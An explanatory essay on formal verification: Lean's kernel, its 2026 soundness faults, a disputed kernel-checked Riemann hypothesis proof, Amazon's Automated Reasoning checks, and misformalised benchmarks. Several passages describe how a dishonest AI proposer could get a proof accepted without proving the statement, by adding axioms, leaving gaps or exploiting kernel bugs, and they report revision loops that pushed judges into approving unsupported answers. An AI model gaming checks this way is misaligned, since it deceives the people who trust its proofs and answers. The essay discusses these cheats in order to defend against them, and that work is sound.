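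Suppose the system gave only finitely many wrong answers. Someone could then list them and have the system check the list before answering. The corrected system would be right about every problem, which no program can be. The proof doesn't depend on how good the system's guesses are, so the result applies to a blind search in alphabetical order as well as to the best model anyone could train.

Infinitely many failures can include very few on the problems that people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released over 700 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, that an internal model had produced when given roughly 4,000 mathematical problems. A better proposer finds more proofs within a given budget, but its failure to find a proof is still only evidence that an inference is invalid, not a certificate. This does little harm if people want certificates only for the inferences they rely on, since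 an argument without a proof then goes uncertified, whether or not it is valid.

### How a kernel checks an untrusted proof

Checking a proof takes no insight, because a program only has to compare each step with the list of axioms and rules. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that people could in theory do this by hand, but they generally leave it to computers because a proof written out in full from the foundations of mathematics has too many steps.

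In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Suppose a stands for Ms Ito, h is a proof of "for every x, if x is F then x is G", and k is a proof of "a is F". Then h works like a function, and applying it to a and k gives the expression "h a k", whose type is "a is G". Lean's kernel computes the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement to be proved. If an AI system tried to argue backwards by giving h a proof of "a is G" (that Ms Ito is owed a refund), the kernel would reject the expression, because h takes a proof of "a is F" in that position.

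For a serious theorem, people and models write short instructions, which large programs expand into full expressions of this kind. The programs may have bugs and the model may be guessing, but neither affects the validity of an accepted proof, because the kernel checks the finished expression from scratch. Users therefore need to trust only the small kernel and not the model, which nobody fully understands.

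But a dishonest proposer could instead prove a different statement, add the conclusion as an axiom, leave a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry", or include code that tampers with the checker while the files compile. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) suggested that one party write the statement, the untrusted agent supply a proof, and a separate tool confirm that the proof is of that statement. A Lean tool called comparator now performs this check. Users can also export the finished proof to a file that contains no runnable code and check it with other programs.

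Checking is mechanical, but it can take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer quickly ran out of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and he declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

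### What vouches for the theory

A kernel's approval can mislead because the program accepts something that is not a proof in Lean's theory, or because the theory itself proves something false. Kang and Kim point out that either problem can occur without the other.

A theory that includes basic arithmetic needs only to be consistent to avoid proving false statements of the form "every number passes this test", where a finite computation can check each number. Suppose the theory proves such a statement, but some number n fails the test. The theory can prove the result of any finite computation, so it also proves that n fails, which contradicts the first statement.

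But "this theory is consistent" is also a universal statement, since it means that no proof ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. A stronger theory can prove it, but then we would need a reason to trust the stronger theory. Even if a theory did prove its own consistency, the proof would be no evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Mathematicians rely instead on their conception of what their axioms describe, and on about a century of work in which nobody has derived a contradiction from the standard ones. The second of these grounds is inductive, so even the most rigorous deductive certificates depend partly on an ampliative inference.

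The philosopher Hartry Field drew a more radical conclusion from Gödel's theorem in *What Is Logical Validity?* (2015). Suppose that "valid" means "necessarily truth-preserving". Someone who accepts a theory could then argue that its axioms are true and its rules are valid and so preserve truth, which makes every theorem true. Since "0 = 1" is not true, they could conclude that it is not a theorem and that the theory is consistent. If every step could be proved within the theory, the theory would prove its own consistency, and so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So at least one step must be rejected. Field argues that it is often the claim that the rules preserve truth, even though the person who rejects this claim goes on using the rules and calling them valid.

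Curry's paradox shows how this can happen with modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A, then B". Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then 0 = 1", and suppose we can always replace a sentence with the statement that it is true, and vice versa.

1. If modus ponens preserves truth, then: if K is true, and "if K is true, then 0 = 1" is true, then 0 = 1.
2. The sentence in quotation marks is K itself, so line 1 reduces to: if K is true, then 0 = 1.
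3. That is K. So K is true.
4. From 2 and 3, by modus ponens, 0 = 1.

Anyone who keeps both the rule and the free exchange must give up the general claim that the rule preserves truth. Field concludes that validity cannot be the same thing as truth preservation, and he explains validity instead by how it constrains belief.

Tarski's remedy was to describe the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. This works well for arithmetic, because set theory can define truth for arithmetical statements and prove that the rules of first-order logic preserve it. Field's argument is therefore no reason to doubt a machine-checked theorem about numbers. It does count against defining validity as necessary truth preservation for all languages at once, including English, in which people constantly talk about what is true. A kernel avoids the issue because it tests only whether each step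 follows the listed rules.

### The kernel faults of 2026

Lean's developers knew of few serious kernel faults before 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026) and Lean 4.34.0 (2026) describe five faults that let someone prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement.

| Fixed in | Who found it | Fault | Effect on other checks |
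|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Hostile code running beside the kernel could make it accept any statement | Comparator was safe |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar | The kernel skipped a check on some nested definitions | Comparator was not safe; the independent checker nanoda did not share the fault |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Answers about which expressions were equal depended on earlier questions | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
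| 4.34.0 | Selsam, with internal models | One test answered "no" when it should have rejected the input | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 4.34.0 | Selsam, with internal models | An overflowing 32-bit counter corrupted memory | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime were safe |

The third fault was subtle. To save time, the kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal, and if it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal too. But its direct test for equality sometimes missed equal expressions, so the result of comparing a with c could depend on what the kernel had compared before. A carefully built file used this to construct a definition whose parts were inconsistent with each other, and derived a contradiction from it. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list more repairs, including one for another fault that could get past comparator.

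Kumar advertised his discovery with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. According to the developers' timeline, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar published on 25 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

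The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, treat these events as proof that formal checking only hides the need for trust. They say a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the model that wrote it, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel, and so on without end. They are wrong about the model, because a kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. They also blame the Collatz episode on blind spots that nanoda shared with Lean. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.2, nanoda did not have the fault found in Lean, and Kumar got past nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug in the same file. Their general worry is still fair, because the fourth fault in the table did affect both programs.

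All five faults required someone to construct a hostile input, so an honest user was unlikely to run into them. But an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted might look for such a fault instead of a proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. Others are more worried, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a public bet on whether, within a year, a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The Collatz file would not have qualified, because reviewers, including Claude, noticed the cheating.

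Developers have responded by writing more checkers, of which Breitner counts 36, and by proving some of them correct. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided that set theory is sound. The proof covers bugs in the program and possible flaws in Lean's own logic, but Gödel's theorem rules out any final assurance that set theory itself is sound.

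### The Riemann hypothesis

These safeguards faced their most important test so far in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The proof was a Lean archive of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which also established the corresponding result for a family of related functions.

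A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Nobody could have read the proof by then, and the communities' confidence came from running programs on it.

A critic, J. L. Nielsen, did read parts of the archive, working down from the final theorem, and concluded that it contained no proof. Schiller (2026) examined the objection in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* Names in the archive suggest that the argument uses geometry, and at one stage the proof must certify that some object meets a geometric condition. Nielsen found that this condition was just "True", so every object met it. The archive also defined a substantive condition, but the proof didn't use it. Nielsen also found that a geometric model was degenerate and that some equalities held only because one side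 was a copy of the other. Nielsen believed the kernel had certified only the tautology "the Riemann hypothesis = the Riemann hypothesis".

Schiller first compiled the archive, which took 52 hours on a machine with 20 cores. He then wrote a program that started at the final theorem and collected every definition and lemma that its proof mentions, directly or indirectly. It found 1,478,219 of them, and a second, separately written program collected the same set. The set included the trivial condition but not the substantive one, which confirmed Nielsen's reading of the code.

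Schiller also traced how the proof uses the certificate. The proof creates it in one place and reads its geometric part in two others, where it immediately packs that part into a new certificate. Schiller found no step that took the geometric part apart to infer anything from it. The proof does use the other half of the certificate, a condition about lattices, elsewhere. To check that his program could detect such uses, he ran it on a small artificial proof containing four, and it found them all. He did not delete the trivial condition and recompile the archive, so the files may need it to compile together. He also did not trace Nielsen's other two observations.

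The objection fails regardless of what the audit found. A lemma of the form "if the condition holds, then P" is empty if nothing can meet the condition, because "if 0 = 1, then P" is provable for every P. But if everything meets the condition, the lemma is equivalent to P. Making the condition trivial therefore makes it easier to satisfy but leaves the lemma at least as hard to prove, and the kernel also checked the lemma's proof. The final theorem has no conditions.

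Equalities that hold by definition are just as harmless. In an example from school algebra, Schiller defines H as (x² + y²)/2. Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy ≤ H. Substituting the definition of H and doubling both sides gives 2xy ≤ x² + y², which is a real theorem, even though its author chose H to make the proof work.

The tautology "the Riemann hypothesis = the Riemann hypothesis" is a different statement from the Riemann hypothesis. It has a different type in Lean, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of one as a proof of the other. Nielsen anticipated a reply like this and answered that the kernel had confirmed only that the pieces of the proof fit together, which did not make the reasoning good. But the pieces of a formal proof fit together by the rules of deduction, so if they fit, the argument is correct.

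Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) make the same point a working rule in *ProofVMM*, a method for auditing Lean projects: once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, auditors can ignore what its internal lemmas mean, however bizarre they look. Trivial lemmas can mislead people when the main theorem is still unproved, which is not the case in Alpöge's archive. In one session that Mickus and Petkevičius examined, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 21 auxiliary theorems that all passed the kernel but made no progress on the target.

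Nielsen's reading does show that the archive explains poorly why the hypothesis is true. People knew that the theorem was proved before they could follow the proof. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the hypothesis from a central inequality, but only reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

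### Derivability, soundness and fidelity

Schiller's audit separates three questions about a machine-checked theorem: whether the formal statement is derivable in the theory, whether the checking programs are sound, and whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Nielsen argued against derivability using evidence about what the intermediate steps mean, but that evidence does not bear on whether the statement is derivable.

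The files can compile even if the statement isn't derivable from Lean's standard axioms, for instance because someone added an extra axiom. Schiller searched the source for ways of bypassing the kernel and found none. The theorem depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean: equivalent statements are equal, a member can be chosen from any nonempty type, and related objects become equal when grouped together. Rubinstein also checked and found the same three.

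The evidence that a theorem is derivable depends on the reliability of the programs that check it. Alpöge's archive uses Lean 4.33.1 (2026), released in August before the version whose notes list Selsam's three faults, so it matters that people used more than one kernel. Rubinstein ran all the files through Lean's kernel again and had nanoda check the 1,484,729 declarations behind the archive's theorems, with no errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the exported proof had also been accepted by con-leche and con-ron, two checkers with correctness proofs, and by several programs in other languages. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten version whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. A false proof could pass all these checks only if it exploited a weakness in every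 program, whether shared or separate, and if either the correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron were wrong or set theory were unsound.

No kernel can establish fidelity, although other programs can help. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof appeared. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly this statement. People who know number theory have to judge whether the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted its few lines and the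 definition of ζ on which it rests.

A less favourable case is the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote. Buzzard notes in the same Xena post that, as of November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

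## What can go wrong in translating sentences into logic?

Suppose the shop's refund rule counts 30 days from purchase, but the formula given to the solver counts them from delivery. Ms Ito bought a kettle on 1 March, received it on 5 March and returned it unopened on 2 April. That is 28 days after delivery, so the solver proves that the shop owes her a refund. But it is 32 days after purchase, so the shop owes her nothing. Running the proof through more checkers would not reveal the mistake, because the proof is valid and the mistake is in the formula.

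Formalisation is the translation of a natural-language statement into a formula of a logic. Customers and doctors rely on the sentences, but solvers and kernels check the formulas, so a proof guarantees something about the sentences only if the formalisation is faithful. Number theorists could check the few lines that formalise the Riemann hypothesis, but a company with a chatbot may have thousands of new answers to check every day, which it can do only if a program translates them.

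### How Amazon's service checks an answer

Amazon Web Services sells such a program under the name Automated Reasoning checks. A company supplies a written policy, and the service tests what a chatbot says about it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe four steps:

1. A language model splits the policy into passages and turns each one into variables and rules, such as "if it is low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". The service merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. People can then inspect, test and correct the rules, but they don't have to.
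2. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into a premise P and a conclusion C, using the policy's variables. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion that entry is allowed.
3. Two more language models translate the same exchange, and a solver compares the results. The confidence score of a pair is the share of translations that entail "if P, then C" without making P contradictory. By default all three must agree.
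4. The solver tests the pair against the policy's rules, M, and returns the first verdict in the table below that applies.

| Verdict | When the service returns it |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text |
| Impossible | The rules contradict the premise (M ⊨ ¬P) |
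| Invalid | The rules and the premise contradict the conclusion (M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C) |
| Valid | The rules and the premise entail the conclusion (M ∧ P ⊨ C) |
| Satisfiable | The rules and the premise entail neither C nor ¬C |

The order of the tests matters because contradictory premises entail every conclusion, a principle called explosion. If the service tested for "valid" first, it would approve any answer whose premise contradicted the rules. Amazon also uses "invalid" more narrowly than logicians, who would call a merely satisfiable answer invalid too.

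### A senior with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the service with an imaginary park. Admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 per cent off, but a $10 processing fee applies whenever there is a discount. Visitors can pay up to half the admission in credits, which are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 and come in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense".

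A senior who has $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough. That answer could be right or wrong, depending on how she pays.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount (40% or 25%) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
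| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, and with 15 credits she has 6 cents to spare. The chatbot's "no" is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it, so the service returns "satisfiable" and shows both scenarios. Two language models that judged the same answer directly, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly concluded that it followed from the policy.

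The example also contains two translation choices that the solver could not check. When people ask whether they can visit, they usually mean whether there is any way to do it. There is a way, so on that reading the chatbot's answer is false. The formula instead leaves the number of credits open, so the answer is only unproven. The difference does no harm here, because the service approves neither false nor unproven answers.

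The rules tax what the visitor actually spends, including the $9 for credits, but the words "final expense" could also mean the full $38.125 admission. That reading could have changed an approval. It makes the tax $3.81, so the visit costs $35.94 with credits and $35.75 without them. If the senior discount applies automatically, neither way of paying fits her budget, and "no" becomes a valid conclusion.

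### What "99.4% soundness" measures

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about published documents. The answer followed from the document in 377 pairs and did not in the other 186. They had made most of the bad answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition or changing a "yes" to a "no". They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, without anyone first correcting the automatically written rules.

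At the strictest setting, the service approved 169 good answers and 10 bad ones. It withheld approval from 548 bad answers and 962 good ones. Three measures follow from these counts:

- "Soundness" is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent.
- Precision, the share of approvals that were right, is 169/179, or 94.4 per cent.
- Recall, the share of good answers that the service approved, is 169/1,131, or 14.9 per cent.

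A sound proof system never derives a conclusion that doesn't follow. Amazon's "soundness" is the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, including the many in which the service approved nothing. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. If a checker approved 3 per cent of these answers at random, about a third of its approvals would be wrong, but its expected score would still reach Amazon's target of 99 per cent.

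An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they report recall beside it. They chose it because their customers run large-scale chatbots and want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable for a company, but someone who has just received an approved answer needs to know the precision, and on this test about one approval in 18 was wrong.

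The same test included language models that judged the answers directly, without any logic.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | "Soundness" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language-model judge, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
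| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, approved almost four times as many good answers as the strictest version of the service, and its approvals were nearly as reliable, with precision less than two points lower. That gap rests on 49 errors by Sonnet and 10 by the service, so it could easily be due to chance. When the service used a single translation, it was no more precise than the judges. A solver's logic is perfect or nearly perfect, but that brought little measurable benefit here, presumably because most of the errors arose in translation.

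The solver did help when a language model kept revising its answers until the checker approved them. Fourteen questions in the test had no answer in the source document. Within ten rounds of revision, Amazon's service approved an answer to one of them, a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, approved answers to all fourteen. The service also returns the rules behind a verdict, so a person can look for mistakes.

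Human vetting improved the results further. An and colleagues compared two sets of rules for Ryanair's refund policy on 62 test answers. With the automatic rules, the service approved 11 of the 44 good answers and 2 of the 18 bad ones. After someone spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 good answers and no bad ones, though about two-thirds of the test answers had been available during the corrections.

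One fault arose from how the language model handled exceptions. Near its start, the policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model turned both passages into rules without exceptions. These contradicted each other, so the service returned "impossible" for a correct answer. Another passage offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't specify whether passengers who flew anyway qualify, so no translator could have settled that from the text.

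### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Even mathematical problems can be vague, though mathematicians choose their words carefully. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, often had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

Problem 728 is to find how large a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Without further conditions, there are trivial answers. If a = n, then a + b − n is b and both products are n!b!, so b can be arbitrarily large. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but his intention was unclear from the problem as stated on the website.

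Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem answers the question originally asked. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes an example. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of the problem, which Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had written from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. People on the problem's web forum agreed to count it as a partial result and agreed on what the full problem should be. Barreto took that version back to GPT-5.2 Pro, and two days after his first announcement Aristotle had proved it. The new theorem keeps a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, and shows that a + b − n can then lie between any two fixed multiples of log n for infinitely many choices of a, b and n.

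People can disagree about whether a formal statement is wrong. Aristotle had earlier proved Problem 124, which turned out to be easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the formal statement as a misformalisation that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. But in the Lean users' discussion to which Rute contributed, one participant wrote that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem in different places, and that Aristotle's theorem correctly stated the easier one.

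Ammanamanchi and colleagues then audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the collections, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program could certify the defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a contradiction among its assumptions. The table gives one version of each collection.

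| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| miniF2F (v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These figures are not error rates, because one problem can trigger several warnings, many warnings are false alarms, and the overall totals count some problems more than once where the versions overlap. ProverBench's high figure comes mostly from 199 uses of an axiom, which let a prover "solve" a problem by citing what it was supposed to prove. The figures can also undercount errors, because automatic checks miss most differences of meaning.

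Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic, in which every operation must return a value. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 and 2/0 is also 0, so a formula that looks the same as the textbook's can mean something different. Other statements left out a condition, such as that a space is finite-dimensional, or half of the question, such as when an inequality becomes an equality. In one CombiBench problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so the theorem followed trivially, because a contradiction implies every statement.

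Sometimes the English statement is already wrong, so a faithful formalisation of it is a false theorem. A ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side of the formula should be u + x√3, with the two letters swapped. The pair x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation but breaks the stated formula, because √3 is not a power of 2 + √3.

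Defects in formal statements can raise or lower an AI prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. But scores on ProofNet fell after people repaired statements that were weaker, and so easier to prove, than the exercises they came from.

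AI provers can also help find such errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, whose maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations. They regularly have AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, try to prove and disprove the statements. When it succeeds, it is usually because the statement was formalised incorrectly. Another advantage is that people wrote and reviewed the statements before anyone had a proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in 2026, a formal disproof of the existing statement confirmed it, so nobody had to wonder whether the prover had worded the statement to suit its result.

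### Comparing several translations

A program that translates a sentence several times can at least detect when the translations differ. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this with 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model formalised each requirement five times, and for 12 of the 64 a solver found situations in which the resulting formulas differed. One requirement set a range of 33°C to 40°C for the temperature of the dialysis fluid. Some formulas allowed both endpoints, others allowed neither, and others allowed 40°C but not 33°C.

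The language model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five translations matched. This removed the ambiguity but did not show that the model had chosen the right endpoint, so the system hands the rewritten text to an engineer. Agreement among translations is also weak evidence when they all come from the same model, as they did here, because the model may misread a sentence the same way every time.

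### Checking a translation against a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, compare the language model's translation with formulas from an independent source. Their program analyses each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, and turns the analyses into formulas by fixed rules. "Every student read a book" has two readings:

- ∀y(Student(y) → ∃x(Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
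- ∃x(Book(x) ∧ ∀y(Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

The second reading requires a single book that every student read. The program certifies the model's formula if a solver finds it equivalent to either reading. It rejects a formula only after comparing it with every reading the program can express, and otherwise abstains.

Clark and Katz tested a method for certifying translations on three collections of reasoning problems. Three small language models translated the sentences, and a separate program drew the conclusions. For comparison, Clark and Katz also used the first translation that the program could run, without checking it. In ProofWriter, a collection of reasoning puzzles in simple English, the method abstained on 22 per cent of the correct translations. More questions go unanswered when conclusions depend on several sentences, because one uncertified sentence blocks the whole question.

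| Collection | Share answered with FOL-Proof | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of answers without FOL-Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% | 85.2% |
| RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% | 88.4% |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% | 98.6% |

The program was right on all of the more than 20,000 questions it answered, which is impressive. Some of the questions it left unanswered had been badly translated by weak models, and it was right to reject those translations. But the puzzles use a narrow range of sentences, and an airline's refund policy would be much harder to translate. Clark and Katz also had to prepare a separate set of conversion rules for each collection of puzzles.

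The certificates depend on the assumption that people could intend every reading the grammar produces. Clark and Katz found cases where this is doubtful. Given a sentence of the form "Some valve is not closed", the program certified the formula for "No valve is closed", because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence. English speakers hardly ever mean that. Anyone who relied on the certificate could validly derive that valve 3 is open, although the original sentence gives no information about valve 3. One test of 3,000 translations had only five such cases, but the program had certified all five.

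### Being wrong only on the safe side

A formula doesn't always have to match a sentence exactly. If a company uses the formula to block dangerous configurations of a computer system, the formula can be too strict but not too lax. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses this to make the translation task easier. Its program collects candidate formulas from a language model, and a solver arranges them from strongest to weakest in a structure called an entailment graph. The program starts with strong candidates and moves to a weaker one only if a language model judges that every additional situation the weaker one allows still satisfies the English sentence.

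Suppose u is a stronger formula, v a weaker one, and s the intended meaning. Any situation that satisfies v satisfies either u or "v and not u". So if u entails s, then v entails s exactly when "v and not u" does, and the language model has to judge only "v and not u". If the model never wrongly accepts a step from u to v, and the search starts from a formula that is strong enough, the program never ends with one that is too lax. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the result is only stricter than necessary. Acar and Goldweber checked the proofs of their theorems in Lean.

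One of the test sentences requires all methods (the operations that a web service offers) to have logging enabled. Of ten candidate formulas, the four in the largest group allowed a service with no methods, because under the standard logical reading of "all", "all methods have logging" is true when there are none. Amazon counts such a service as a violation. A majority vote would have picked a formula that allows it, whereas the entailment graph led to one that also required at least one method.

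Acar and Goldweber tested 64 properties of Amazon's cloud services. In 44 cases, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. In the other 20, their program always chose a safe formula, and 18 times it chose the one an expert considered correct. Majority voting chose an unsafe formula five times. When the same language model judged each whole formula against the sentence, without the graph, the result was unsafe in five cases, and the model rejected every candidate in six more.

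A larger test on 152 sentences went less well. A review found three unsafe choices, and there may have been more, since people inspected only the choices a language model had flagged. In ten further cases, no candidate was strong enough. Acar and Goldweber count these as abstentions and report that at least 98 per cent of the choices were safe. But the program did not detect the problem itself, because it does not check whether its strongest candidates are adequate. If those ten cases count as failures, the figure falls to 91 per cent.

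The theorem also depends on the language model never wrongly accepting a step. In the 20 disputed cases, the model accepted 30 steps, of which a solver confirmed 22, found 1 wrong and could not decide 7. Even this measurement assumes that the expert's formula gives the true meaning of the sentence.

### Whether a proof can certify fidelity

Acar and Goldweber write, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence". Programs can prove that two formulas are equivalent or that one is stronger than the other. But to prove that a formula is faithful to a sentence, a program would need the sentence's meaning in a form that a proof can refer to. That would be another formula, and we could ask whether it was faithful too.

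A complete formal grammar of English that computed the meaning of every sentence wouldn't solve the problem, because linguists write grammars to fit the way people speak and revise them when they don't fit. The valve sentence is evidence against one part of such a grammar. That evidence came from studying how people understand "some" and "not", and could not have come from work inside the formal system.

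The shop could also declare the formula to be its refund rule. Its staff would then have nothing to translate, and a solver could determine what the rule implies. But Ms Ito would still read the English version on the website, and it would be no more certain than before that this version matches the formula.

People therefore have to trust a translation on ampliative grounds. Experts have read it, it gives the right results in cases where the answer is known, and provers have found no suspiciously easy proof or disproof. For a short statement in well-understood mathematics, this evidence can be strong enough that the remaining doubt hardly matters. For an airline's policy, the evidence is much weaker, and a single new case can show that the translation is wrong. The 94 per cent precision of Amazon's approvals covers the whole process from sentence to verdict, and a better solver would probably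 barely change it.

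## Should the conclusion of a valid inference be believed?

Even a faithful translation and a flawless proof can lead to a conclusion that nobody should believe. Suppose a clerk asks the shop's assistant how much to refund, and it reasons:

- The shop owes every customer who returns an unopened item the price she paid for it.
- Ms Ito has returned an unopened kettle, for which she paid 4,500,000 yen.
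- So the shop owes Ms Ito 4,500,000 yen.

The argument is valid, and until now the clerk had no doubts about either premise. But kettles don't cost 4,500,000 yen. Somebody typed three extra zeros, so the clerk should stop believing the record rather than pay out.

### Implication and inference

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman sharply distinguished implication, which is a relation between statements, from inference, which is a change in what someone believes. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) describes reasoning as a procedure for revising beliefs, which removes some and adds others. The rule that q follows from p and "if p, then q" always holds, but it isn't about belief. There are many exceptions to the advice that someone who believes p and "if p, then q" should also believe q. For example, if q is absurd, it may be better to give up p.

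A sensible conclusion may still not be worth adding to one's beliefs. "Ms Ito returned a kettle" implies "Ms Ito returned a kettle or pigs can fly", and infinitely many other statements that are just as useless. Harman thought it would be irrational to clutter a finite memory with them. He accepted that people believe many things implicitly, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply them. But implicit beliefs take up no memory, and he meant his principles of inference to apply only to explicit ones.

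Harman also found exceptions to the view that logic only requires people to avoid inconsistency. Someone who meets a paradox may lack the time or skill to find the faulty step, and can reasonably leave the contradiction unresolved while taking care not to draw conclusions from it. And any sensible person believes that at least one of their beliefs is false, which means their beliefs cannot all be true.

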